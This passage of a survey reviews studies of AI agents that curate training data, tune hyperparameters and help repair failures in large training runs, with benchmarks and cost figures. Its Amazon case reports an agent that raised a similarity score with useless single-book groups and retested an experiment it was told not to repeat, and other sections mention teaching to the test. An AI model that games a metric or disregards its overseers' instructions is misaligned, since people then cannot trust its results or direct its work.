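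The average rose by only 0.3 points, and results varied much more between sessions (a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 0.3). A developer who can run several sessions and keep the best one should benefit from this scaffold, but one who can run only a single session might not. With the rule about evidence and hypotheses, the agent gave concrete support for 91 percent of its rounds instead of 57 percent, but its models got worse. Developers therefore still need to check the trained model, even when the agent documents its reasoning well.

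The average result also kept improving, without a clear limit, when sessions ran for up to 50 rounds. With the published-method rule, the best result came within the first ten rounds, and later rounds mainly improved weaker sessions.

Agents did even better on a smaller pretraining task, choosing image-caption pairs for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Claude Code's selection scored 0.166 over 38 tasks, compared with 0.147 for the best existing filter and 0.134 for the full dataset. Its lead over the best filter is far larger than the variation between random seeds.

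In another trial, the agent could rewrite examples as well as choose them. Each round, it had to read the model's wrong answers, name a type of failure, find related training examples, and have a second model rewrite them. Rewriting with fixed templates scored 32.6. The agent scored 34.1 after ten rounds and 34.7 after twenty with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model as the rewriter. It scored only 32.8 after ten rounds with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, so the choice of rewriter mattered a great deal.

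This kind of rewriting can easily become teaching to the test, because the agent reads the test questions the model got wrong. The overlap check looks for exact copies and shared runs of eight words, so it would miss a new example that trains the same narrow skill in different words. Only a separate benchmark would reveal the problem.

### ParetoRSI-Gym: five subjects at once

*ParetoRSI-Gym* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did test the resulting models on questions the agent had never seen, and it also made the task more realistic. Over five rounds, agents had to find their own datasets on Hugging Face and improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and code at the same time. Each round allowed up to 40,000 examples and 15 million tokens, and gave the agent about 30 minutes and a $3 budget. After training, the agent saw the model's scores and individual answers, and could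 continue from the latest model or go back to an earlier one.

Three agents each worked on three base models. Claude Code with Opus 5 had the best average gain, at 2.3 points. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.6 points, and CheetahClaw, an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model, lost 0.3. Nearly all of Claude Code's gain came from two base models, mainly Ministral 3, whose average rose by 5.3 points. Olmo 3 hardly improved.

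These figures are for the model with the best feedback scores in each run. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, that model came from before the final round. Claude Code's final models gained only about 1.0 point on average, so more than half of its improvement depended on going back to an earlier round. A fixed program can do that by saving every model and keeping the one with the highest feedback score. But the model it keeps usually won't be the best in every subject, because different rounds suited different subjects.

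In the second round of one run, Claude Code improved Ministral 3 in mathematics and code but lowered its medical score. The agent noticed, went back to the first round's model and rebuilt the medical data. The resulting model was at least as good as the original in all five subjects, but the gain in mathematics disappeared over the next two rounds.

### Why mathematics got worse

Mathematics was the weak subject for every agent. Claude Code's best models lost more than 4 points on both Qwen3 and Ministral 3. In one run on Olmo 3, the score fell by 20.1 points in the first round. The agent wrote in its notes that it had chosen short solutions to fit more examples into the token budget, and that these had taught Olmo 3 to stop its usual long reasoning before answering. In the second round, the agent switched to long reasoning with only a seventh as many mathematics examples, and the score rose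 above its starting point.

The agent's budget choice looked sensible but misjudged what the model needed, and the agent corrected it after seeing a score, as the loop is meant to allow. The damage would have been harder to spot if the agent had seen only a combined score for all subjects.

The largest gain was in Ministral 3's medical score, which rose from 23.7 to 38.5. Part of it came from learning how to answer, because the original model often didn't finish with an option letter. The answer format carried over to the final test even though the instructions had warned the agents that learning one would not help there. For four of the five subjects, all except code, the final questions came from the same benchmark as the feedback.

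The agents rarely looked closely at the data they were choosing. In 49 of 50 logged rounds, the agent saw previews and summary statistics but didn't open a single full example. In one of those rounds, it selected 25,908 examples. Each agent also tended to choose some of the same datasets from run to run. Two runs of the same agent shared about 24 percent of their datasets, compared with 7 percent for two runs of different agents. Using the same base model in both runs made no difference to the overlap, which suggests that the agents weren't adapting their choices much to the model they were training.

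Wang and colleagues also tried having a person choose the examples. The agent still found and downloaded the datasets, but the person reviewed the entries and decided which to use, with the same token budget. These are the average scores over the five subjects:

| Base model | Before training | Best agent | Person choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 46.9 | 46.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 26.9 | 32.2 | 39.1 |
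| Olmo 3 7B | 38.5 | 38.7 | 39.7 |

The person did better on two of the three models. The biggest difference was in mathematics on Ministral 3, where the person's selection raised the score from 38.9 to 65.7 and the agent's lowered it to 34.6. The agents could find suitable data, so their main weakness was probably deciding what to keep. However, the person wasn't better at everything, and lost about 8 points in science on Ministral 3 and 6 on Qwen3. The person may also have spent much longer reviewing entries than the half hour an agent had for a round.

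The scaffold made a large difference here too. When the same DeepSeek model was used to improve the same base model, the average gain was 4.3 points in Codex, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw. Each figure comes from a single run, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, the differences are a reason for caution in attributing a failure to the language model, since a different scaffold might have prevented it.

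### Handing over more of the recipe

Some projects let agents choose the training settings along with the data. PostTrainBench gives an agent a base model, a target benchmark, computing power and a time limit, and lets it decide the rest. The agent has a lot of freedom, but it also has to write the data loading and training code, and it's easy to lose track of which change caused which result.

*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests a more orderly approach on PostTrainBench's tasks. The agent first lists datasets, mixtures and training settings that suit the task. A language model then proposes combinations from the list, and a search algorithm picks the most promising one to train. An already tested program runs the training. On six benchmarks in mathematics, code, and science and health, this raised a 1.7-billion-parameter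 model's average score to 41.1, while the best open-ended agent reached 15.4 with the same language model. The gap was smaller for a 4-billion-parameter model, at 53.8 against 40.8. Much of the benefit probably came from not having to rebuild the basic software for every attempt.

*TREX* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between one agent that reads papers and plans experiments and another that codes and runs them. The system arranges its experiments as a tree and returns to promising branches. It also examines the model's wrong answers after each experiment, because a single score is little help in deciding what to change. Ma and colleagues report larger gains than expert-designed recipes achieved on several of ten fine-tuning tasks. In their molecule-generation example, however, the agent trained a Qwen model and the experts had trained Llama models, so it's hard to tell how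 much of the difference came from the agent. *DataMaster* (2026) uses a similar tree but concentrates on the data, and its shared memory carries findings between branches.

Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026), working with Alibaba, took more care over how agents interpret results. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, they describe a system in which the agent that analyses an experiment doesn't see the hypothesis behind it. This makes it harder for the agent to bias its analysis towards that hypothesis. The system chooses a strategy using one set of benchmarks and then tests it on others.

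For mathematics, the agent's choice of training data beat a random choice by 5.85 points on four held-out benchmarks, where a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was right. The average accuracy of a single attempt rose by only 1.7 points. The largest reported gain, 13.34 points on a 2025 mathematics competition, amounts to four more problems out of 30. Ding and colleagues also found that later improvements on the visible benchmarks didn't always carry over to the held-out ones.

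When models are small and the job is narrow, an agent can train and test every idea it has. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system from Fastino Labs that does this. Most of its training runs take between 2 and 30 minutes. It can also repair a model already in use, rejecting any update that breaks more than two answers the old model got right. Such a limit would be useful in ParetoRSI-Gym, where agents often improved one subject by damaging another. On a set of school science questions, Fastino's agent first raised a small Llama model from 5.3 to 61.3 percent by teaching it the answer format. The model reached 72.6 percent in the sixth round and scored below that in all of the next five.

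### What people fixed in advance

The word "autonomous" appears in many of these papers, but the agents had quite different jobs.

| System | What the agent decided | What people fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DataEvolve | Cleaning instructions | The corpus, its eight categories, the four roles, the number of rounds and the scoring method |
| AutoData | The program that selects documents | The pool, the measurements for each document, the amount of text, the training code and both goals |
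| Curation-Bench | Which examples to use and, in one trial, how to rewrite them | The pool, model, training settings, benchmarks and overlap check; in some trials, the research routine |
| ParetoRSI-Gym | Datasets, examples, which earlier model to continue from, and some training settings | The five subjects, the benchmarks, the budgets and the training method |
| PostTrainBench tasks, as Liu and colleagues ran them | The menu of datasets, mixtures and settings | The base model, benchmarks, time limit, training program and two templates for generating data |
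| TREX | Data, training settings and the plan of experiments | The task, base model, benchmark and a library of data tools |
| Agentic Data Engineering | How to select or order data, or how to reward answers | The pool, model, training budget and benchmarks; a person also decides whether to adopt the result |
| Pioneer Agent | Data, settings and the form of the training answers | Rules for data quality, the available models and the limit on broken answers |

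People chose the goal and the final test in nearly every case. Pioneer Agent is the closest to an exception, because it can build its own validation set from a description of the task. That saves work, but a misunderstanding of the task could end up in both the training data and the validation set.

The agents also benefited from much earlier curation. DataEvolve and AutoData started from collections that Nvidia had already filtered, and the fine-tuning agents mostly used datasets that others had assembled. None of them had to turn a raw web crawl into a complete pretraining corpus. An agent doing that would have to make many choices whose effects appear only in combination, and it could test only a few of them at a realistic size.

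## Setting hyperparameters

Engineers automated much of hyperparameter tuning long before language models could help with it. An engineer lists the settings and a range for each. A conventional search program then proposes values, gets back the score of a trial run, and proposes new values. A language model agent that takes over this job has to beat both people and this software, which costs almost nothing to run.

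### How search algorithms choose the next trial

Random search draws the value of each setting at random from its range. This works better than trying every combination on a grid, which would take about 6 billion trials for 14 settings with five values each. A grid also tests few distinct values of each setting. In 100 trials, a ten-by-ten grid over the learning rate and a second setting tests only ten learning rates, while random search tests 100, which helps if the learning rate matters a lot and the second setting hardly matters.

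Unlike random search, TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) uses the results of past trials to choose new ones. It sorts past trials into a good group, such as the best tenth, and a group with all the others. It estimates how common each value is in the good group, $\ell(x)$, and in the other group, $g(x)$, then proposes values for which $\ell(x)/g(x)$ is high. If large batches keep crashing the chip, those trials go into the second group and TPE mostly stops proposing large batches.

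CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws its proposals from a bell-shaped cloud of probability,

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(m, \sigma^2 C),$$

where $m$ is the centre of the cloud, $\sigma$ its overall size and $C$ its shape. After a batch of trials, the program moves $m$ towards the best ones, stretches $C$ in the directions that led to improvement, and makes $\sigma$ larger or smaller. It can learn that settings depend on each other. For example, if deep models do well only with low learning rates, $C$ comes to link the two, and CMA-ES proposes them together.

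Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings. The model gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $s(x)$ for settings nobody has tried. One common rule picks the $x$ with the highest $\mu(x)+\kappa s(x)$, where a larger $\kappa$ makes the program explore more. (This assumes that higher scores are better.)

These programs use no information about what a learning rate is. They learn everything about the problem from the trials, and would tune the temperature and baking time of a cake the same way.

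### Why nobody searches at full size

The training run that served as the example for quality filtering, with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, takes $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. By the same rule of six operations per parameter and token, a proxy run with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes

$$6 \times 10^{9} \times (2 \times 10^{10}) = 1.2 \times 10^{20},$$

so the large run costs as much as 50,000 proxy runs.

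At the speed of Hugging Face's tests for SmolLM3, one such proxy run would take about 130 chip-hours and cost about $260 at $2 per chip-hour. The large run would take about 6.4 million chip-hours and cost about $13 million. Search algorithms often need a few hundred trials, and 300 trials at full size would cost almost $4 billion.

Developers therefore search with small models and then work out what the results imply for a large one. The best learning rate for a small model is usually too high for a large one, so they can't simply reuse it.

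### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A scaling law for hyperparameters is a formula, fitted to many small runs, that predicts the best setting for a larger one. *Predictable Scale* (2025) describes how to find one. In one experiment, the team trained 120 models from scratch with different combinations of learning rate and batch size to find which worked best. Over many such experiments, the best batch size depended mainly on the amount of training data, while the best learning rate depended on both the amount of data and the model size.

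*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports exponents for the case where the batch size stays fixed. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the best learning rate is roughly

$$\eta^* \propto N^{-0.54} D^{-0.25}.$$

A model ten times larger should therefore have a learning rate about 29 percent as high, and ten times as much data lowers the rate to about 56 percent. If the developer also adjusts the batch size, however, the best learning rate rises with more data, because more data favours larger batches, which allow a higher learning rate. A developer who took the data exponent from a study of one setting and used it in the other would change the learning rate in the wrong direction.

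*Scaling Law for Language Models Training Considering Batch Size* (2024) describes a grid search with a 350-million-parameter model in which the best learning rate rose more slowly than the batch size and eventually levelled off.

Another approach is to build the network so that the best settings stay the same as it grows. This is the purpose of muP (maximal update parametrization), which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021. Each output of a layer is a sum over all of its inputs. With the usual training methods, one step changes every weight by about the learning rate $\eta$, and these changes tend to push the sum in the same direction. In a layer with $n$ inputs, the output therefore moves by about $\eta n$, so a layer twice as wide changes twice as much per step. muP cancels this by dividing the learning rate of such layers by their width:

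$$\eta_{\text{large}} = \eta_{\text{small}} \times \frac{n_{\text{small}}}{n_{\text{large}}}.$$

If a learning rate of 0.01 is best for a model 256 units wide, muP uses 0.000625 for one that is 4,096 units wide. It also adjusts the random starting values of the weights. An engineer can then tune a narrow model and use the resulting settings for a wider one.

muP corrects for width, but large models are usually deeper as well and train on more data. *Power Lines* (2025) examines an earlier rule that combined muP with a scaling law for data, and concludes that it holds only for small models or for models that grow only in width. Developers therefore still have to check the predicted settings on medium-sized runs.

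Even a well-predicted learning rate can cause instability. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of which are used for each token. At the learning rate that the scaling laws predicted, the outputs of the experts (the parts the model switches between) grew unstably. The team kept the learning rate and added a penalty on those outputs. A search algorithm couldn't have proposed this solution, because the penalty wasn't among the settings it could search until somebody invented it.

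Yandex also went beyond very small runs, comparing data, architectures and settings by training each version from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, about a ninth as many as in the main pretraining stage. Some data augmentation methods that worked in short runs needed substantial changes before they helped at full scale.

### Karpathy's autoresearch loop

In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small program called autoresearch that lets an agent improve the training of a language model with about 50 million parameters. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the result, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the model and the training code, and the agent may edit all of it. The third contains instructions that a person writes.

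The loop is simple:

1. The agent edits the training code.
2. The program trains the model for five minutes on one chip.
3. It measures the model's bits per byte on text kept out of training.
4. The agent keeps the edit if the score improved and undoes it otherwise.

The Olmo team used the same measure for its proxy runs, but only on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Autoresearch applies it to all of the test text, and lower is better in both cases. A score of 0.98 means that a compression program using the model's predictions could store each byte of text (8 bits) in 0.98 bits on average. Dividing by bytes rather than tokens keeps the score comparable if someone changes how the model splits text into tokens.

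Because of the time limit, the loop takes little compute, but the limit also affects which models score best. A larger model learns more from each token but gets through fewer tokens in five minutes, so the agent is looking for the best model for a five-minute run on that particular chip.

### Nine methods on the same task

Because autoresearch trains a real language model and costs little to run, researchers can use it to compare agents with search algorithms. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods. They ran each method with three random seeds, allowing 24 hours of training time on one chip per run. This limit did not include the time a method's language model took to generate its output.

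A program found the hyperparameters automatically by collecting every fixed value with a name in capitals from the training script. This gave 14 settings, including the number of layers, two batch sizes, four learning rates, and a pattern for how far back each layer can look in the text. People set the allowed ranges. The methods were:

- four conventional ones: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, a form of Bayesian optimisation that makes its predictions with decision trees
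- two versions of LLAMBO, in which a language model predicts how well candidate settings will do
- an agent that sees the past trials and proposes values for the 14 settings
- an agent that edits the training code, as in Karpathy's original
- Centaur, a new combination of CMA-ES and a language model

Most methods that used a language model used Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The team also ran the code editor and Centaur with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the best scores from the three runs, and the share of trials that crashed because the model didn't fit in the chip's memory. The starting settings scored about 0.991.

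| Method | Bits per byte | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code editor, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code editor, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| LLAMBO, original version | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
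| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later version | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

Opus 4.6 tied with TPE when it edited code, although Ferreira and colleagues write that it still fell short. The gap is only 0.0002, and with three runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.0019, nearly ten times as large. Centaur's lead over TPE with Opus 4.6 is a little over twice its standard error, which is encouraging but not conclusive with so few runs. Its lead with Qwen is within seed noise.

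The agent limited to 14 settings did poorly, finishing 0.0136 behind TPE and barely improving on the starting settings. Its search was too cautious. Its average step between trials was about a seventh the size of TPE's, so it spent 24 hours making small changes to settings that were already reasonable.

That agent ran on Qwen with extended reasoning switched off, and the team did not try Opus 4.6 in the same role, so the result gives little evidence of how well a stronger model would tune the 14 settings. With Qwen in both roles, letting the agent edit the code improved its score from 0.9904 to 0.9814. With a 0.8-billion-parameter model, the agent scored about 0.991 whether or not it could edit the code.

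### Running out of memory

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that avoiding memory failures matters more than exploring widely. This can't be the whole explanation, because the method with the fewest failures came last, and SMAC did well with a 36 percent failure rate. Trials that run out of memory also stop within 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 successful trials in its 24 hours, compared with about 280 for TPE.

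The failures are more useful as a sign of whether a method learns from experience. TPE and CMA-ES soon learned which settings were too large for the chip. The original version of LLAMBO saw every past failure and still crashed almost as often as random search. (The later version hid failed trials from the part that makes predictions, so its 61 percent is less telling.)

Among the agents that edited code, stronger models caused fewer crashes. Of the 0.8-billion-parameter model's trials, 19 percent ran out of memory, compared with 5 percent of Opus 4.6's. Avoiding crashes matters more at full size, where a crash can waste far more than 30 seconds.

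### How Centaur combines the two

Centaur lets CMA-ES run the search and brings in a language model for some of the trials. Each trial goes as follows:

1. CMA-ES proposes values for the 14 settings.
2. With a probability of 30 percent, the language model gets a turn. It sees the proposal, the centre, size and shape of CMA-ES's cloud, the five best trials so far and the last 20 trials. It may replace the proposal with its own.
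3. The training program runs the trial.
4. CMA-ES updates its cloud from the result, whoever proposed the values.

The last step matters most because it lets CMA-ES learn from the language model's suggestions. The two methods also draw on different information. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143, and an attention window that reached far back in the text for every layer. The language model changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, which are powers of two and suit the chip better. It also shortened the window in every layer to save memory. The revised settings achieved the best score of the run up to that point.

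The language model rarely accepted a proposal unchanged, and Qwen 27B replaced every one it received. In the one run examined closely, the model made 32 percent of the proposals and 25 percent of the improvements, so its proposals succeeded slightly less often than those of CMA-ES. It may have helped mainly by keeping CMA-ES out of poor regions. CMA-ES alone ranged from 0.9741 in its best run to 0.9829 in its worst, and its results varied about seven times as much as Centaur's with Qwen.

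Giving the language model more control made the search worse. Qwen's score worsened to 0.9902 when it had 80 percent of the turns. With 10 percent of the turns, the 0.8-billion-parameter model reached 0.9744, almost the same as Opus 4.6 with 30 percent. That setting had only two runs, but the result suggests that the model's share of the turns can matter as much as the choice of model.

### Do language models learn from the results?

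A search algorithm updates its internal state after every trial, but a language model's parameters stay fixed during the search, so it can use the results only by reading them in its prompt. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works without prior knowledge of the problem. The models had 50 trials to find the lowest point of an unknown function and were given only the allowed ranges and the results of their own guesses.

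The strongest model in the test, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, beat CMA-ES on 89 of 100 functions that had many good low points. It lost on 60 of 100 functions based on physical systems, where the lowest point was more isolated, and on 32 of 48 functions with five settings. The models searched greedily. When Redko and colleagues gave them ten random points to start with, each model's next guess was close to the best of those points. Telling the models to act like a Bayesian optimiser didn't change this.

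Greedy search is less of a problem when the first guess is good, and language models have a lot of information about sensible learning rates. But the fixed-settings agent in the autoresearch test also searched greedily, and it did badly.

*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) reports a more direct test. A language model chose 128 genes to switch off in each of five rounds, to find those with a strong effect on a cell. In one version, the model saw the true results after each round. In another, the researchers shuffled the results among the genes, which made the feedback useless. The table shows the number of effective genes found, averaged over five datasets.

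| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen 2, 7 billion parameters | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

Shuffling did no harm, so the models were apparently not learning from the results. The two open models are weak evidence for this, because picking genes at random would have found about 31, so they had little skill to lose. Claude's result is more informative because it did much better than chance. It evidently knew something about genes beforehand but gained nothing from four rounds of feedback.

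These are old models, and choosing among 18,000 genes is very different from adjusting a learning rate. *FGSS-BO* (2026) includes a more recent version of the test, on a cell-culture problem. Over six runs, the final results were slightly better with true feedback, but the difference was well within the noise. However, only one part of the system received shuffled results, and the other parts could have compensated because they still received the true ones. A better test would shuffle all the results for a late-2026 model while it tunes a training run.

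### Giving an agent a search algorithm

Centaur gives the language model a fixed role in the search. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Sara, a system developed at Meta in which the agent is in charge and uses Bayesian optimisation as a tool. Before each trial, Sara can get proposals from the tool, check how reliable the tool's predictions are, or narrow the search ranges. It then decides what to try.

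The researchers tested Sara on LCBench, a collection of results for small neural networks trained with different hyperparameters. The table shows how far each method's best settings were from the best known result, so lower is better. Each figure is the median of ten runs on one dataset.

| Method | Airlines | Covertype | Dionis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread trials | 2.29 | 10.40 | 12.52 |
| Ax, standard Bayesian optimisation | 1.30 | 3.63 | 3.01 |
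| LLAMBO, Opus 4.8 | 1.21 | 3.38 | 4.95 |
| Centaur, Opus 4.8 | 2.78 | 9.36 | 15.57 |
| Sara, Opus 4.8 | 1.21 | 3.50 | 2.60 |
| Sara, GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 3.41 | 2.42 |

Sara was at least slightly ahead of Ax on all three datasets. Sara had read a description of the task, so its first trials were already in a sensible region, while Ax had to find that region by trial and error. Without the description, Sara improved at about the same rate as Ax.

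Centaur, the winner on autoresearch, did little better than evenly spread trials here, and on two datasets it did worse. A lead on one task is therefore a weak reason to choose a method. Brunzema and colleagues suggest that Centaur loses time at the start because it runs CMA-ES alone before using the language model. LLAMBO, by contrast, did much better than in the autoresearch comparison, where it ran on Qwen. This supports the suspicion that a weak model caused some of the poor results for language models with fixed settings.

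Unless Sara was instructed to make its own decisions, it could simply accept whatever its tool proposed. The researchers also found that language models recognised standard test functions, even disguised ones, and could then use what they remembered of the solution. Autoresearch builds on public code that many people have discussed online, so newer models may have an advantage there that they would not have on a company's private model.

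Sara can also adapt when the goal changes. In one demonstration, it was looking for the most accurate model within a computing budget when a person asked instead for the whole trade-off between accuracy and computing. Sara rewrote the problem and kept using all the earlier results. With an ordinary search algorithm, an engineer would have had to do this by hand.

### When the agent can change the code

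So far, the agents have gained little over search algorithms when tuning settings that people had already listed. They have a clearer advantage when the best improvement isn't on the list. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge et al., 2026) turned Karpathy's loop into nine tasks. In each, the agent had to reduce one quantity, such as the number of parameters or the training time, while keeping the model's score below 1.05 bits per byte. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra could edit the code and had up to 100 experiments per task. The search algorithm TPE had the same limit but could change only the hyperparameters on a fixed list.

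| Cost to reduce | Starting program | TPE | Best agent, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 13.2 |
| Training tokens needed (millions) | 399 | 388 | 152 |
| Training time needed (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 |
| Operations per token (millions) | 239 | 100 | 52 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.4 |
| Time to generate text (milliseconds) | 465 | 231 | 50 |

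TPE halved the number of parameters and cut memory to about a seventh by changing settings alone. To save more, the agents had to change how the model works. A normal model of this kind has eight layers, each with its own parameters. In the parameter task, agents found that the model could use one layer eight times and learn only how strongly to apply it each time. Tuning the existing settings could not have produced this design, although researchers were already working on similar ones.

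TPE couldn't make the changes that helped most, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the two search methods. It does show how much a fixed list of settings can leave out. Each search used only one random seed, so small differences between agents mean little.

Being able to edit code didn't always lead to better results. With GPT-6 Astra, three of the six agent systems did worse than TPE on at least one task. One of them stopped, on average, after about 30 of its 100 experiments. A simple loop that tried one change at a time and kept the improvements came second with both language models, ahead of several more elaborate systems that used teams of agents or trees of hypotheses.

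Agents also tend to adjust settings even when they could change the model's architecture. *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026) describes an agent that had to improve a small network's architecture. It changed the model's computation, not just its settings, in 60 percent of runs. Training it to choose better research directions raised this to 73 percent. But the trained agent got the higher final score in only 55 of 100 paired comparisons with the untrained agent, which could easily be chance.

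Some settings, such as how the software divides work between chips, affect only how fast training runs. These suit an agent well because a short run is enough to measure speed. *ATTUNE* (2026) describes an agent that tunes them one change at a time and can read the source code to find out what each option does. Fixed checks outside the agent block any option that would change what the model is trained to do, so the agent can't gain speed by making the task easier.

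### Twelve weeks at Amazon

Each trial in these experiments took minutes, but a company's training jobs usually take much longer. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of using the same loop on Amazon's book recommendations. The recommendation models aren't language models, but the work of improving them is similar.

The larger of the two systems places books close to each other if a customer might buy them together. Its score is how often a customer's next purchase is among the six nearest books. Each trial took 9 to 19 hours on several chips. Engineers had spent four weeks tuning the system by hand before the agents started.

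| Who made the changes | Best score |
|---|---|
| Engineers | 3.79% |
| One agent, limited to settings and architecture options | 3.73% |
| One agent, editing all the code | 4.17% |
| The same, with a second agent that repairs the code before each run | 5.48% |
| The same, with a third agent that suggests a new direction when progress stops | 6.90% |

As in the autoresearch comparison, an agent limited to the existing settings did not improve on a good conventional result. The improvement came from changing the code, and most of it came after the team added the other two agents. The second agent found 14 faults in the first script it checked, including one that would have left seven of eight chips idle for more than ten hours.

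The third agent gave its most useful advice after the first agent had spent five trials combining the same compressed data in different ways. It pointed out that the problem was the input, not the model, and told the first agent to describe each book by the books that people buy with it. Within three trials, the score rose from 5.48 to 5.98 percent.

The table probably overstates what the extra agents contributed. Each stage began with the discoveries of the last, and a single agent might have improved further with more time. The final figure is also from the best of 11 days of purchases. The average over those days was 6.18 percent, still 1.63 times the engineers' score. Chandran and colleagues measured everything on past purchases, and trials with real customers were still under way.

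The other system groups books under shared codes. Its trials took less than an hour, and the agent could change only settings and the design of one part of the model. Those changes were enough here to raise a measure of similarity between books in a group from 0.348 to 0.691. The engineers had spent only two or three days on this system, so they had probably left more room for improvement. A person then suggested using a different kind of data, which raised the measure to 0.735.

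### What went wrong in the trials

The Amazon team found five recurring problems. Many trials failed for technical reasons, including 18 percent of those in the larger system. The agents repeated failed experiments, kept making tiny changes after progress had stopped, and ignored the resources a trial would need. They also never checked whether the score was a good measure.

Written instructions didn't prevent the repetition. The smaller system's agent was told that training for 100 passes over the data caused overfitting (learning the examples by heart) and that it should not test this again. The agent still tested it at least six times, each time giving a reason why the situation was now different. A search algorithm doesn't have this problem because it can't come up with reasons to disregard a recorded result.

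The last problem was the hardest to fix. The agent in the smaller system raised the similarity score by creating more and smaller groups. Many of these groups contained a single book, so they counted as perfectly similar but were useless. People had to limit the number of levels and add other measures. In more than 150 trials, the agent never met all three of the team's targets at once. The team concluded that the targets conflicted and solved the problem with a program outside the model.

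In the larger system, however, an agent noticed without being asked that the engineers' version covered only about 17 percent of the books, because the rest had no record of being bought with another book. While working on something else, the agent added a way to place the other books by their descriptions. It could detect the gap only because its instructions happened to include statistics about the data.

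### Short trials and long runs

An agent that works with ten-minute trials can find settings that work well only in ten-minute runs. Chen and colleagues tested this by training six winning programs from their tasks for an hour. At first the six did very well, and one reached the same quality as the starting program after 30 minutes with 43 percent fewer tokens. But by the end of the hour, all six were behind the starting program, which had reached 0.9295 bits per byte, compared with 0.9365 for the best of the six.

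Much of the cause was a hyperparameter, the learning rate schedule. Training programs usually lower the learning rate during a run, and the agents had fitted the schedule to short trials. In the program that saved so many tokens, the learning rate was almost zero after 27 minutes, so the model learned little in the second half of the hour.

The ideas in the winning programs were still useful. The researchers gave an agent a collection of them and had it search again, this time with an hour of training per trial. It found a program that reached 0.9112 with the same number of parameters as the starting program. A developer could do the same at larger sizes by keeping an agent's architecture changes as candidates, then using a scaling law or a search algorithm to retune the learning rate and its schedule for the length of the real run. An hour on one chip is far less compute than a full pretraining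 run, so each idea would need testing at several sizes before anyone relied on it.

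## Finding and repairing failures during a training run

A failed search trial wastes a few minutes on one chip, but a full-size training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks. All of them have to finish a step before any can start the next, so one faulty chip can stop the whole run. *LLM training at scale* notes that Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, an early open model, records the errors and fixes from two months of training on about 1,000 chips. For the largest Llama 3 model, Meta used 16,384 chips for 54 days. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an interruption about every 2.78 hours, or roughly 470 over the run.

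The more chips a cluster has, the more often one of them fails. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* puts the average gap between failures at three minutes for a cluster of a million chips. Nobody could repair failures by hand at that rate.

Some failures are obvious and others leave no visible sign, which largely determines how hard they are to repair.

| Failure | What the operators see | Usual repair |
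|---|---|---|
| Crash | The run stops with an error message | Replace the faulty machine or undo a code change, then resume from a checkpoint |
| Stalled or slow machine | The run waits without an error, or every step takes longer | Find the machine that behaves differently, replace it and resume |
| Loss spike | The training loss suddenly jumps | Wait, or return to a checkpoint and then skip some data or change a setting |
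| Silent error | The loss falls as usual | Test the parts of the software separately, fix the fault, and decide whether to start again |

### Crashes

Conventional software already repairs most crashes. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, uses a system called ByteRobust, which covered 778,135 training jobs over three months. Of the recorded incidents, 36 percent were errors in CUDA, the software that runs programs on Nvidia's chips, and 17 percent were restarts by engineers to change the code or data.

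The same symptom can have different causes. In ByteDance's large jobs, 62 crashes in one month involved a program reading memory it had no right to read. Faulty infrastructure caused 21 of them and the engineers' own code caused 41. ByteRobust therefore doesn't try to work out the cause at once. It tries the quick repairs first:

1. Small checks run every few seconds on the network, chips and operating system. If one points clearly to a machine, the system removes that machine and brings in a spare.
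2. If the cause is unclear, the system pauses the run, tests the chips and connections, and removes any machine that fails.
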